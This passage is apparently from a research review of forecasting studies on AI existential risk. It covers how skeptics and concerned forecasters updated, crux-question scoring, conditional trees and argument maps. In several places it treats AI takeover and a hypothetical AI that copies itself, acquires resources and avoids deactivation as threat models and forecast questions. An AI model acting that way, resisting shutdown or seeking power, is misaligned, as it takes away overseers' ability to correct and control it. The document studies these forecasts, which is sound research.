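The drops total 55 percentage points. The three participants who cited the response of policymakers or the public account for 38 of those points, including 30 from one who went from 60% to 30%. If those three had kept their starting forecasts, the group's median would have stayed at 25%, and its mean would have fallen by about 1.5 points instead of 5.

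The participant who went from 65% to 55% did attribute the change to the forum discussions and the quick forecasts on possible cruxes. But the drop reflected the 10% chance they now gave to an AI takeover that leaves some humans alive, which did not count as an existential catastrophe. They had not become more optimistic about keeping control of AI, so their answer to a question about losing control might not have changed.

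The change from 22.9% to 17.5% looks more like a concession. The concerned group often argued from what happened to other species when humans arrived, and this participant found evidence that those species had fared better than the participant had assumed. The published explanation omits the link to that evidence, so it is unclear whether a skeptic supplied it.

The effects of political news and argument also partly overlap. The skeptics argued that people would react to a growing danger, and someone who had been hearing this for weeks might have paid more attention when governments began to react. The participant who went from 21% to 18% attributed the change mainly to thinking harder about regulation, which the discussion could easily have prompted. If the discussion caused that change and every drop that nobody tied to the news, it explains 20 of the 55 points. That figure is generous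 because it includes the reclassified takeover and the drop with no stated reason.

### Why skeptics moved in both directions

One skeptic stayed at 0.5% throughout. The other ten changed their forecasts, though one only to correct a typo.

| Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.1% | A dangerous period while AI gains power; AI might not care about humans at all |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | A closer reading of the definition; the fears of AI's own developers; unknown unknowns |
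| 0.1% | 0.12% | Uncertainty about AI's development; people may come to depend on AI in risky settings |
| 0.05% | 0.07% | 77 years is a long time to forecast with certainty |
| 0.000001% | 0.0001% | Expected to raise the forecast within seven years anyway |
| 3% | 2% | Rose after a discussion, then fell because regulation might slow AI |
| 1.5% | 1% | Consistency with calculations for another question |
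| 0.2% | 0.1% | Had been "hedging up" |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | No reason for the fall; a later, partial rise because most people were higher |
| 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | Typo |

The skeptic whose forecast rose from 0.4% to 1.1% is the best candidate for real persuasion. This skeptic worried about a period when AIs would exert more and more control over people without yet being clearly superior, and also came to think it more likely that an AI would have no connection with humans. Indifferent AI is a central part of the concerned group's case. But the skeptic attributed the change to "considerable thought" and didn't mention anyone else's argument.

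The skeptic who began at 3% did name a conversation about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. This skeptic raised their estimate of that particular danger to 4%, partly because the other person's overall estimate of the risk was higher than they had expected. After the project formally ended, they kept thinking and lowered their estimate below where it had started. They now expected new regulation and less sharing of open-source AI to nearly halt progress. A survey taken right after the conversation would probably have made the exercise look successful.

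A different kind of argument moved the skeptic who started at 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. On a call, this person asked how likely it was that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, and answered that there was about a 50% chance, with any change almost certainly upward. But a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If a forecast has a 50% chance of rising and otherwise stays the same, that average is higher than today's forecast, so today's forecast is too low. The skeptic saw this and multiplied the forecast by ten. They later multiplied it by ten again, this time with "very little in the way of logic".

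That participant's total change is 4.6 in log-odds. With the typo excluded, the skeptics' forecasts rose by an average of 0.37 in log-odds. With this participant also excluded, the remaining nine skeptics' forecasts fell by an average of 0.10. The direction of the group's average change therefore depends on how many zeros one forecaster put in a probability.

The size of the typo is unclear. The forecaster said they had entered one in ten million but meant one in a million, a tenfold difference. The published forecasts differ by a factor of a thousand, so somebody may have confused fractions with percentages.

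Two skeptics moved further from the concerned group after doing calculations. One lowered their forecast from 1.5% to 1% to match their answers to another question. The other worked through a series of questions from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who estimates the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. The result was about a hundredth of their forecast, so they cut the forecast in half. Breaking the problem into steps doesn't necessarily bring forecasts closer together, because someone who doubts several steps a little will get a very low number.

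### How much credit the discussion deserves

Six of the 22 participants gave a reason for updating that clearly came from the project, such as a forum discussion, a call, another question or other participants' forecasts. Only three of the six ended closer to the other side: the concerned participant who reclassified some takeovers, the skeptic who went from 0.1% to 0.2% partly after rereading the definition, and the skeptic whose forecast rose from one in a hundred million to one in a million. None of the three is a clear case of someone accepting an opponent's argument about AI and staying persuaded.

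The discussion may have influenced some of the skeptics who said only that they had thought more about it, since people often forget where they picked up an idea. But it could account for only small changes, and the participant with the largest change in percentage points, from 60% to 30%, cited public events as the reason.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had somewhat similar results. When Isch and colleagues questioned participants, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

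The participants also gave little weight to each other's estimates as evidence. By the end, the skeptics knew that eleven well-informed people saw far greater danger than they did, and the concerned group knew that nine forecasters with excellent records saw almost none. Only two people, both skeptics, said that learning of someone else's higher estimate had raised their own, and both still finished with lower estimates than they had started with.

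### Could each side state the other's case?

Rosenberg and colleagues checked whether the groups failed to converge because they never understood each other. After the project, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's own arguments with the other group's summary of them.

Each group summarized the other's arguments well. The skeptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the evidence is mostly theoretical and that people will probably manage to control AI. The concerned participants listed much the same points when summarizing the skeptics' case. The skeptics correctly reported the concerned group's arguments that AI is progressing quickly, that nobody knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue the goals people intend), that past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented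 and that competition discourages caution. One skeptic wrote part of the summary in the concerned group's voice, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

The skeptics argued that AI would not be dangerous enough to cause extinction by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues' list of the concerned group's summaries has no direct counterpart to this argument, although a few concerned participants mentioned how slowly businesses adopt new technology. The skeptics' summaries left out the concerned group's argument that survival, too, would require many things to go right. The skeptics also added the argument that a danger this large deserves precautions even if it is unlikely. This argument fits their own low estimates of the probability, but the concerned participants rarely made it.

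The test has several weaknesses. The researchers judged the similarity themselves, while a stricter version would ask independent judges to tell the genuine arguments from the other side's imitations. Participants answered only after the project, so it is unclear how much of their understanding came from it. A person can also state an argument accurately without grasping why anyone finds it convincing.

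The organizers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether that group had understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not. Some participants, satisfied or not, may have been judging only manners, but a few complained in their comments that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong.

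Rosenberg and colleagues describe the project as evidence against explaining the disagreement by poor engagement or misunderstanding. They call this evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because three or four hours of direct conversation each is not enough to rule out a deeper misunderstanding. The participants had clearly heard the main arguments, though, so unfamiliarity with those arguments can't explain the disagreement.

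### Agreement over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of futures, and the resulting survey found more common ground than the eight weeks of argument had produced. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The skeptics and the concerned group gave median probabilities of 90% and 88%, but they disagreed about what would happen after it arrived.

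| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI, or people using it, cut the population by more than half | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
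| Middling well-being | 10% | 25.5% |
| Very high well-being | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 4% | 20.4% |
| No powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

Very low well-being meant that people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10, and very high meant above 8. The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

The skeptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned group to both kinds of very low well-being, and only about a third as much probability to a future in which people rate their lives above 8, so they were not optimists by this measure. The concerned participants expected AI to turn out either extremely badly or extremely well, whereas the skeptics put more weight on the outcomes in between.

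The survey then grouped the first six outcomes in the table as severe harms and asked when one of them might first occur.

| Severe harm from AI | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives a 40% chance of severe harm within 1,000 years for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, the figures that Rosenberg and colleagues emphasize. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also makes this its main point, saying that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period.

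The agreement is real but less exact than it looks from those two numbers. Medians for separate questions need not add up to 100%, and the skeptics' four add up to about 110%. Their first three rows add up to almost 40%, the same as for the concerned group. But at least three-quarters of the concerned participants gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding severe harm for 1,000 years than the median skeptic did.

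The two groups may also have had different harms in mind. Going by the medians in the first table, extinction accounts for less than 1% of the skeptics' probability of severe harm before 2100, and about two-thirds of the concerned group's. The survey did not ask about extinction alone after 2100, so nobody knows whether the groups would agree on its probability.

The skeptics and the concerned forecasters were closer on a question that covered more outcomes and a longer period. In log-odds, the gap between them was 5.8 on existential catastrophe by 2100, 1.9 on all severe harms before 2100, and 0.4 on the same harms over 1,000 years, so the wider range of outcomes accounted for most of the narrowing. In percentage points, the wider range made the gap slightly larger, at 27.4, and the longer period reduced it to 10. Nobody had to change their mind, because the organizers had found a question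 on which people who disagreed about 2100 were already fairly close.

The two groups' views on timing remained far apart. Participants gave the year, if any, by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future and to have as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics. Three skeptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

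The skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but did not expect it to be in charge until 2450. To understand the gap, the researchers read the skeptics' written reasons and called three of them. The skeptics expected many important tasks to still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and they expected AI's physical abilities to lag well behind its mental ones. They also thought high costs or deliberate decisions might keep powerful AI out of wide use. Two of them doubted that AI could learn much more from reading text, and said they would revise their expectations if it could learn from sensory data as people do.

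## Crux questions and belief networks: how much people said they would update

The skeptics who said they would revise their expectations if AI learned from sensory data were predicting how their own beliefs would change. The 2023 collaboration collected hundreds of such predictions by asking participants for the probability of an event, usually by 2030, and the probability of an existential catastrophe if that event happened. Their answers show only which events they expected to change their minds, and people can be wrong about how they will react to something years away.

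### Value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the main question. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. The entropy of a probability *p* is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), using base-10 logarithms.

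In one of their examples, Alice puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if that happened, her estimate would rise to 28%. Her two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 20%, so her estimate would fall to 15.7% if it didn't happen.

| | Chance | Alice's estimate of catastrophe | Entropy |
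|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | 20% | 0.2173 |
| AI copies itself and avoids shutdown | 35% | 28% | 0.2575 |
| It does not | 65% | 15.7% | 0.1887 |

The weighted average of the last two entropies is 0.2128, so the VOI is 0.2173 − 0.2128, or 0.0045. The bad news would leave Alice less certain than she is today, because 28% is closer to 50% than 20% is. The most informative question possible would settle whether the catastrophe is coming, so its VOI would be the full 0.2173. The VOI of her question is about 2% of that, roughly the same percentage as for the concerned group's best questions for 2030.

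The percentage is more useful than the raw score for comparing the two groups. A question can reduce entropy by at most about 0.24 for someone at 25%, but by only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, so almost any question has a raw score near zero for a skeptic.

### Value of discrimination

The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer to a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by adding up how much each person would improve their forecasting score by adopting the other's view, if the other is right. For a yes-or-no question, this sum equals the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds, again to base 10. The measure combines the two scales on which the collaboration's results looked so different.

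Suppose Alice is now 99% sure that AGI is coming and puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% whether or not it comes. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance and puts the risk at 60% if it comes and 0.4% if it doesn't, or 1% overall. Their disagreement starts at 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if AGI never did, because Bob's estimate would drop to 0.4%.

Averaging these two outcomes requires a single probability that AGI will arrive. The method gets it by multiplying the two people's odds and taking the square root. Alice's odds are 99 and Bob's are 1/99, so the combined odds are 1, or a 50% chance. The expected disagreement is then about 0.77, and the VOD is about 0.5.

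A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, whose answer should increase the pair's disagreement. But Alice is almost certain that their disagreement will vanish, and Bob is almost certain that it will grow, so neither believes the 50% figure.

### What would move each side

Every two weeks, the organizers picked around 11 of the roughly 250 ideas for cruxes and turned them into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 questions this produced. The organizers then developed the best ideas into four more rigorous, in-depth questions, which took about an hour each and covered AI regulation, dangerous capabilities, escalating disasters caused by AI, and explosive economic growth. The growth question ran to 2070 and the others to 2030.

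The table shows the strongest questions for 2030. Each score is the group's median share of the maximum possible VOI.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: score | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 2.43% | 3% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.00% |
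| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds certain dangerous capabilities in AI | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0.45% |

Each group's top question was about people it already trusted. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. If the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%, the median skeptic's would rise to 1%. The concerned group gave some weight to superforecasters changing their minds, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimates at all. One of them, Gus,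 explained that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

Whether trusted peers will change their minds is a poor crux in CFAR's sense, because it is no easier to settle by argument than the original dispute and leaves open what evidence would persuade the peers. Following them can still be sensible, since they would presumably change their minds only if something surprising happened.

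Apart from these questions about peers, Rosenberg and colleagues found no overlap between the two groups' top cruxes. The concerned group's top cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the skeptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power. This finding depends on ranking questions by raw VOI. When they are ranked by share of the maximum VOI, the question about dangerous capabilities is second for the skeptics and in the top five for the concerned group.

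Individuals had stronger cruxes than their groups. The median concerned participant's own best question scored 5.3%, and the median skeptic's scored 9.5%. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% would score 5.3% on a question about an event with a 20% chance of happening if the event would cut their estimate to about 6% and its absence would raise it to about 30%. These figures are probably too high, because picking the best of more than 30 rough answers favors those that are high by chance. They still suggest that people differ in what would change their minds, even when they agree about the risk.

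### The best shared crux

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the VOD of each question for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. A question about dangerous capabilities was the best convergent crux for 49 pairs, counting its quick and in-depth versions together, and no other question was the best for more than seven. The dangerous capabilities question asked whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals (a group that tests AI models, now called METR) or a similar project would conclude that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the lab.

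The pair with the median score, as a share of their initial disagreement, was Yael from the concerned group and Blake from the skeptics.

| | Chance of a positive finding | Risk estimate now | If positive | If negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

If evaluators found the capabilities, Yael would become more worried, Blake would hardly react, and they would end up further apart. The question is convergent only because both expect a negative answer, which would reassure Yael.

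The pair's combined probability of a positive finding is 22%, and their expected disagreement falls by 5.35% on the VOD scale. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the gap of 22.7 points and get an expected gap of 21.5. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives 21.7. By either method, the project's best shared crux should bring the pair about one point closer.

Even that point depends on whose probabilities we use. Weighted by Yael's own probabilities, Yael's two possible future estimates average 22.9%, which is already Yael's estimate, so Yael has no reason to expect convergence. Blake thinks a positive finding is about half as likely as Yael does, and should expect the gap to shrink by about 1.8 points. The published figure is a compromise between these expectations, which amounts to predicting that Yael is overestimating the chance of a positive finding.

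The groups made similar predictions about each other. If we use the concerned group's probabilities for a positive finding, the median skeptic should learn about 120 times as much from this question, measured in raw value of information (VOI), as the skeptics themselves expected. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a mismatch like this is an opportunity to bet.

Blake was also less responsive than many skeptics. A positive finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's median would stay at 25%. That would narrow the gap between the medians by only about one percentage point, but by 40% in log-odds. The concerned group's median barely moves partly because people in that group disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some would worry more because dangerous AI had come sooner, and others would be relieved that evaluators had caught the problem.

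A skeptic called James gave several reasons for staying calm, including that the models might have the three abilities only weakly and that the discovery might lead people to strengthen their safeguards. A related problem with all such forecasts, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, is that two people answering the same question may have different events in mind. When asked to suppose that an AI resists shutdown, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may imagine something that barely meets the definition.

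### Questions that changed nothing or widened the gap

Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median person in both groups, which means that at least half of each group would not have updated at all:

- whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- whether AI would write five published review articles and five top-ten apps on its own
- whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment
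- whether AI would become a much higher priority for one US party's voters than for the other's
- whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of AI pursuing convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources
- whether 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other scientists would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents pursue such goals

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the project's public data, includes a simple example of an uninformative question. Eve, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance that AI would play a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks and that a breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. If both happened, her estimate of the risk would still be 3%.

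Some questions may have scored zero because of how the organizers worded them. Participants on both sides thought it mattered whether AI would seek resources and resist shutdown, and the question about dangerous capabilities was largely about that. But one concerned participant thought the published demonstrations in that question would be easy to produce, and another objected that everything depended on who judged them. On the economic growth question, participants pointed out that US growth had reached 4% before without advanced AI.

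Explosive growth looked like a promising crux in the tournament's follow-up survey. The collaboration asked whether growth would exceed the same threshold, 15% in a single year, in any year up to 2070. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum, but it was a divergent crux, and the median pair's disagreement was expected to grow by 5.3%.

The main reason is that participants disagreed about whether explosive growth would be good news. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would have no effect. Those who found it reassuring took it as a sign that people had managed to control very powerful AI. Six of the 11 concerned participants were in this reassured group. The concerned participants' median chance of such growth was 43%, compared with 2% for the skeptics. If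 the skeptics are right and the growth never comes, those six will become more worried and the gap between the two sides will widen. With a group so evenly divided, one or two different participants might have turned the question into a convergent crux.

The question about the five alignment researchers was the most divergent. Riley, a concerned participant whose forecast was 30%, would fall to 15% if three of the researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would not change her forecast either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so they should expect to disagree by about 33 points instead of 30.

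### How reliable are these predictions?

The organizers asked two of the questions twice, first quickly and then in depth, which gives a rough check on the answers. On the question about dangerous capabilities, the concerned group's median probability of a positive finding fell from 40% to 25%. The skeptics' median probability of catastrophe after such a finding rose from 0.25% to 1%.

The change was more striking for the question about escalating disasters caused by AI. In the quick version, the median concerned participant's estimate after such disasters would be 37%, well above their usual estimate. In the in-depth version, it would be 17%, well below. The wording may have differed between the two versions, and either direction is defensible, because a disaster would show that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. But if people can't predict which way an event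 would move them, precise scores for their expected updates mean little.

Participants also changed their main estimates during the project, so the same person could start from a different number on different questions. The organizers never asked what people would believe if an event did not happen. They calculated it from the other answers, as in Alice's example, so any error in those answers carried over into the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants to see which rankings could be due to chance, the ranks of the concerned group's top two questions were fairly stable, but many of the other questions were hard to tell apart.

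### Conditional Trees

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes by individually interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. Thirteen of the experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and one put it below 1%.

Interviewees first gave their own estimate. They then named events that were at least 10% likely by a certain date, often 2030, and would greatly raise that estimate. They chose the best one and said what their new estimate would be if it happened. They repeated this for two later dates, each time assuming the earlier events had happened. The result is a conditional tree, a simple belief network in which each event changes the probability of what follows. The researchers offered $1,000 for questions that turned out to be among the most valuable, and wrote 75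 forecasting questions from the interviews.

Eight superforecasters who had taken part in the 2023 collaboration spent about a minute on each question. Five of the researchers' colleagues, who knew the concerned experts well, guessed which questions those experts would find informative. The researchers used these answers to shorten the list, and the superforecasters eventually spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six questions.

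The colleagues guessed badly, and for events due by 2030 their rankings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own scores. That could be chance, since each question had only four or five expert answers, but it is a reason not to assume that people who know a group's arguments also know what would change its members' minds.

The superforecasters' top question, at 6.3% of the maximum VOI, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would fail to respond effectively. The second, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or other parts of ordinary life by 2030. The second score came largely from one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%.

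The experts' top question, at 14.7%, was whether there would still be no aligned AGI by 2070. If there were none by then, the experts would on average become about one and a half times as worried. The superforecasters would become slightly less worried, possibly because they took "no aligned AGI" to mean no AGI at all.

The experts also expected to learn far more from later events. Their average score was 5.9% for questions about 2050 to 2070 and 0.6% for questions about 2030. This supports one explanation for the collaboration's weak cruxes, that 2030 is too early to settle much about 2100.

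McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. By the superforecasters' scores, the new questions about 2030 were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). Those about later dates were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

The comparison is biased toward the new questions because the researchers had already filtered most of them for high scores, partly using the same superforecasters, while they chose the website questions for popularity. To check their filter, they also kept two new questions drawn at random from those that ranked in the bottom half for both groups. These two averaged 0.14%, about the same as the website questions' 0.12%. The interviews clearly produced some better questions, but much of the measured advantage must come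 from selecting the best of 75.

### What if several alarming things happened?

The 2023 collaboration asked about one event at a time, so it didn't show whether several events together would bring the two sides much closer. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events: the million deaths, large numbers of people being shut out, cheap pathogens capable of causing extinction, and developers having to shut down an expensive AI because it sought power.

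The superforecasters' average estimate at that point was 0.94%. If all four events happened, it would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%. If none happened, it would fall by about two-thirds. The concerned experts' average was already 17% without assuming any of the four events.

Two of the project's seven superforecasters actually changed their estimates of extinction risk between July 2023 and early 2024, although the project was not designed to measure beliefs before and after. One estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. In log-odds, both changes are bigger than almost any skeptic's rise during the collaboration. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either the news or the work of thinking through the scenarios could explain the changes, but without a control group it is impossible to tell which.

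They propose surveying participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether beliefs move as predicted. This would test the method directly, although some of the original participants may be hard to find by then.

### Mapping the argument without measuring beliefs

Other projects have tried to lay out the whole dispute. In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, which diagrams controversial claims about alignment and the links between them. They wanted to help researchers locate their disagreements, and deliberately left out some important premises that the field already accepted. They did not record what anyone believed before or after using the diagram.

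The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, by David Manheim, Samuel Martin and colleagues, developed this diagram into a larger software model that could hold probabilities. In principle, two people could enter their own numbers and see which differences most affected the result. But Aryeh Englander, a contributor, said in a forum comment, apparently about this project, that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or formal elicitation of people's views. The project also published no before-and-after measurements.

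Belief networks from 2025 and 2026 also seem to lack surveys of people's beliefs before and after using them. Kestin and Soares surveyed a Harvard audience before and after a talk in 2026, but the audience did not work through a network of claims.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) is the most detailed recent map of disagreements about AI, and it involved no participants. It used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models broke each argument into premises and labeled them as current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments, including those of guests who had never met, to find the premises on which they conflicted.

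On existential risk, the models found 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments. Claims about causes made up 40% of the underlying disagreements and forecasts 26%, both well above their share of the premises. Claims about current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements. Values accounted for another 11%. In one pair, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expected AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy argued that some failures would allow no second chance.

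Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, so the extraction seems reliable. Deciding which disagreements are fundamental takes more judgment, and the models did this themselves. The study also covers only what guests said in public. It did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after seeing such a map, so it cannot show whether a map would change anyone's mind.

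Koçak and colleagues find their result somewhat hopeful because people can update forecasts as evidence accumulates and test claims about causes through research. The crux scores suggest that this could take a long time. Skeptics and concerned participants also disagreed mainly about causes and the future, and the best question they found for the rest of the decade was expected to narrow their disagreement by about one percentage point.

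## What happened to beliefs when predicted events arrived

Crux exercises are based on the assumption that people will update their beliefs when the facts come in, and some now have. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. In November 2026, a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Forecasters in the tournament and the 2023 collaboration had answered questions about events like these, and most had thought such early success unlikely.

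### The tournament's resolved questions

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's 38 resolved questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI ability.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
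| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the first Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030, according to Rosenberg and colleagues.

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now trust the experts more. Multiplying the four ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 only if the results were independent. The same general improvement in language models contributed to all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

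The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. In all these cases the experts expected more change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. That would explain how the two groups could differ so much on AI and still be about equally accurate overall.

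The institute also tested whether more accurate forecasters gave different estimates of the risks by 2100. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous they think AI is, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that resolved questions will settle the larger dispute. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to act on it, so the obvious substitute is to listen to whoever has been most accurate so far. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly given low estimates of the risk, an outsider would have had a reason to lower their own.

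The test was also weak. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A simple rule that predicted no change beat the individual forecasters, as did one that extended the current trend. People can score well on such questions by expecting nothing unusual, which doesn't help them judge whether the century will be unusual. With only 38 questions, luck also has a large effect on the scores, which makes any real correlation harder to see.

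More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would be further evidence in favor of the experts' forecasts about the pace of progress. However, most of the disagreement about extinction remained in the tournament's follow-up survey even when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecasts for 2100.

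### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had given their own probabilities for the Olympiad in November 2021, before the tournament began, as part of a longer series of conversations. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected AI progress to be fairly smooth, while Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, thought sudden jumps more likely.

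Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), an AI built before the contest had to win gold under contest conditions, including the time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem (usually problem 6 under his rule) in one of those years.

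Christiano also wrote down in advance how he would update. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a very rapid jump to far greater abilities) from 30% to 50%. Each change would roughly double the odds. He did not say how a gold medal would change his probability of catastrophe.

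In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI both reached gold at the International Math Olympiad. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), each solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. Traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the forecasts, had argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems after that year's contest. Christiano had told them that only the 2025 contest would now count. According to a comment below his original post, the market resolved to "yes" and Christiano confirmed the result.

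Christiano had written that his update would be "somewhat more limited" if AI won gold in only some of the years without being able to solve the hardest problems. The 2025 result looks like that case, so by his own plan he should have moved toward shorter timelines, but by less than the figures above. The comment shows that he accepted the outcome, but it doesn't show whether he updated, because it includes no new probability from either man.

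Observers also have to decide how much more to trust Yudkowsky. He gave twice as much probability to what happened, which by Bayes' rule should double his weight relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about 10%, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. Christiano suggested these updates, but a reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question and proposed an increase of about 5% for Yudkowsky instead. Christiano largely agreed and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

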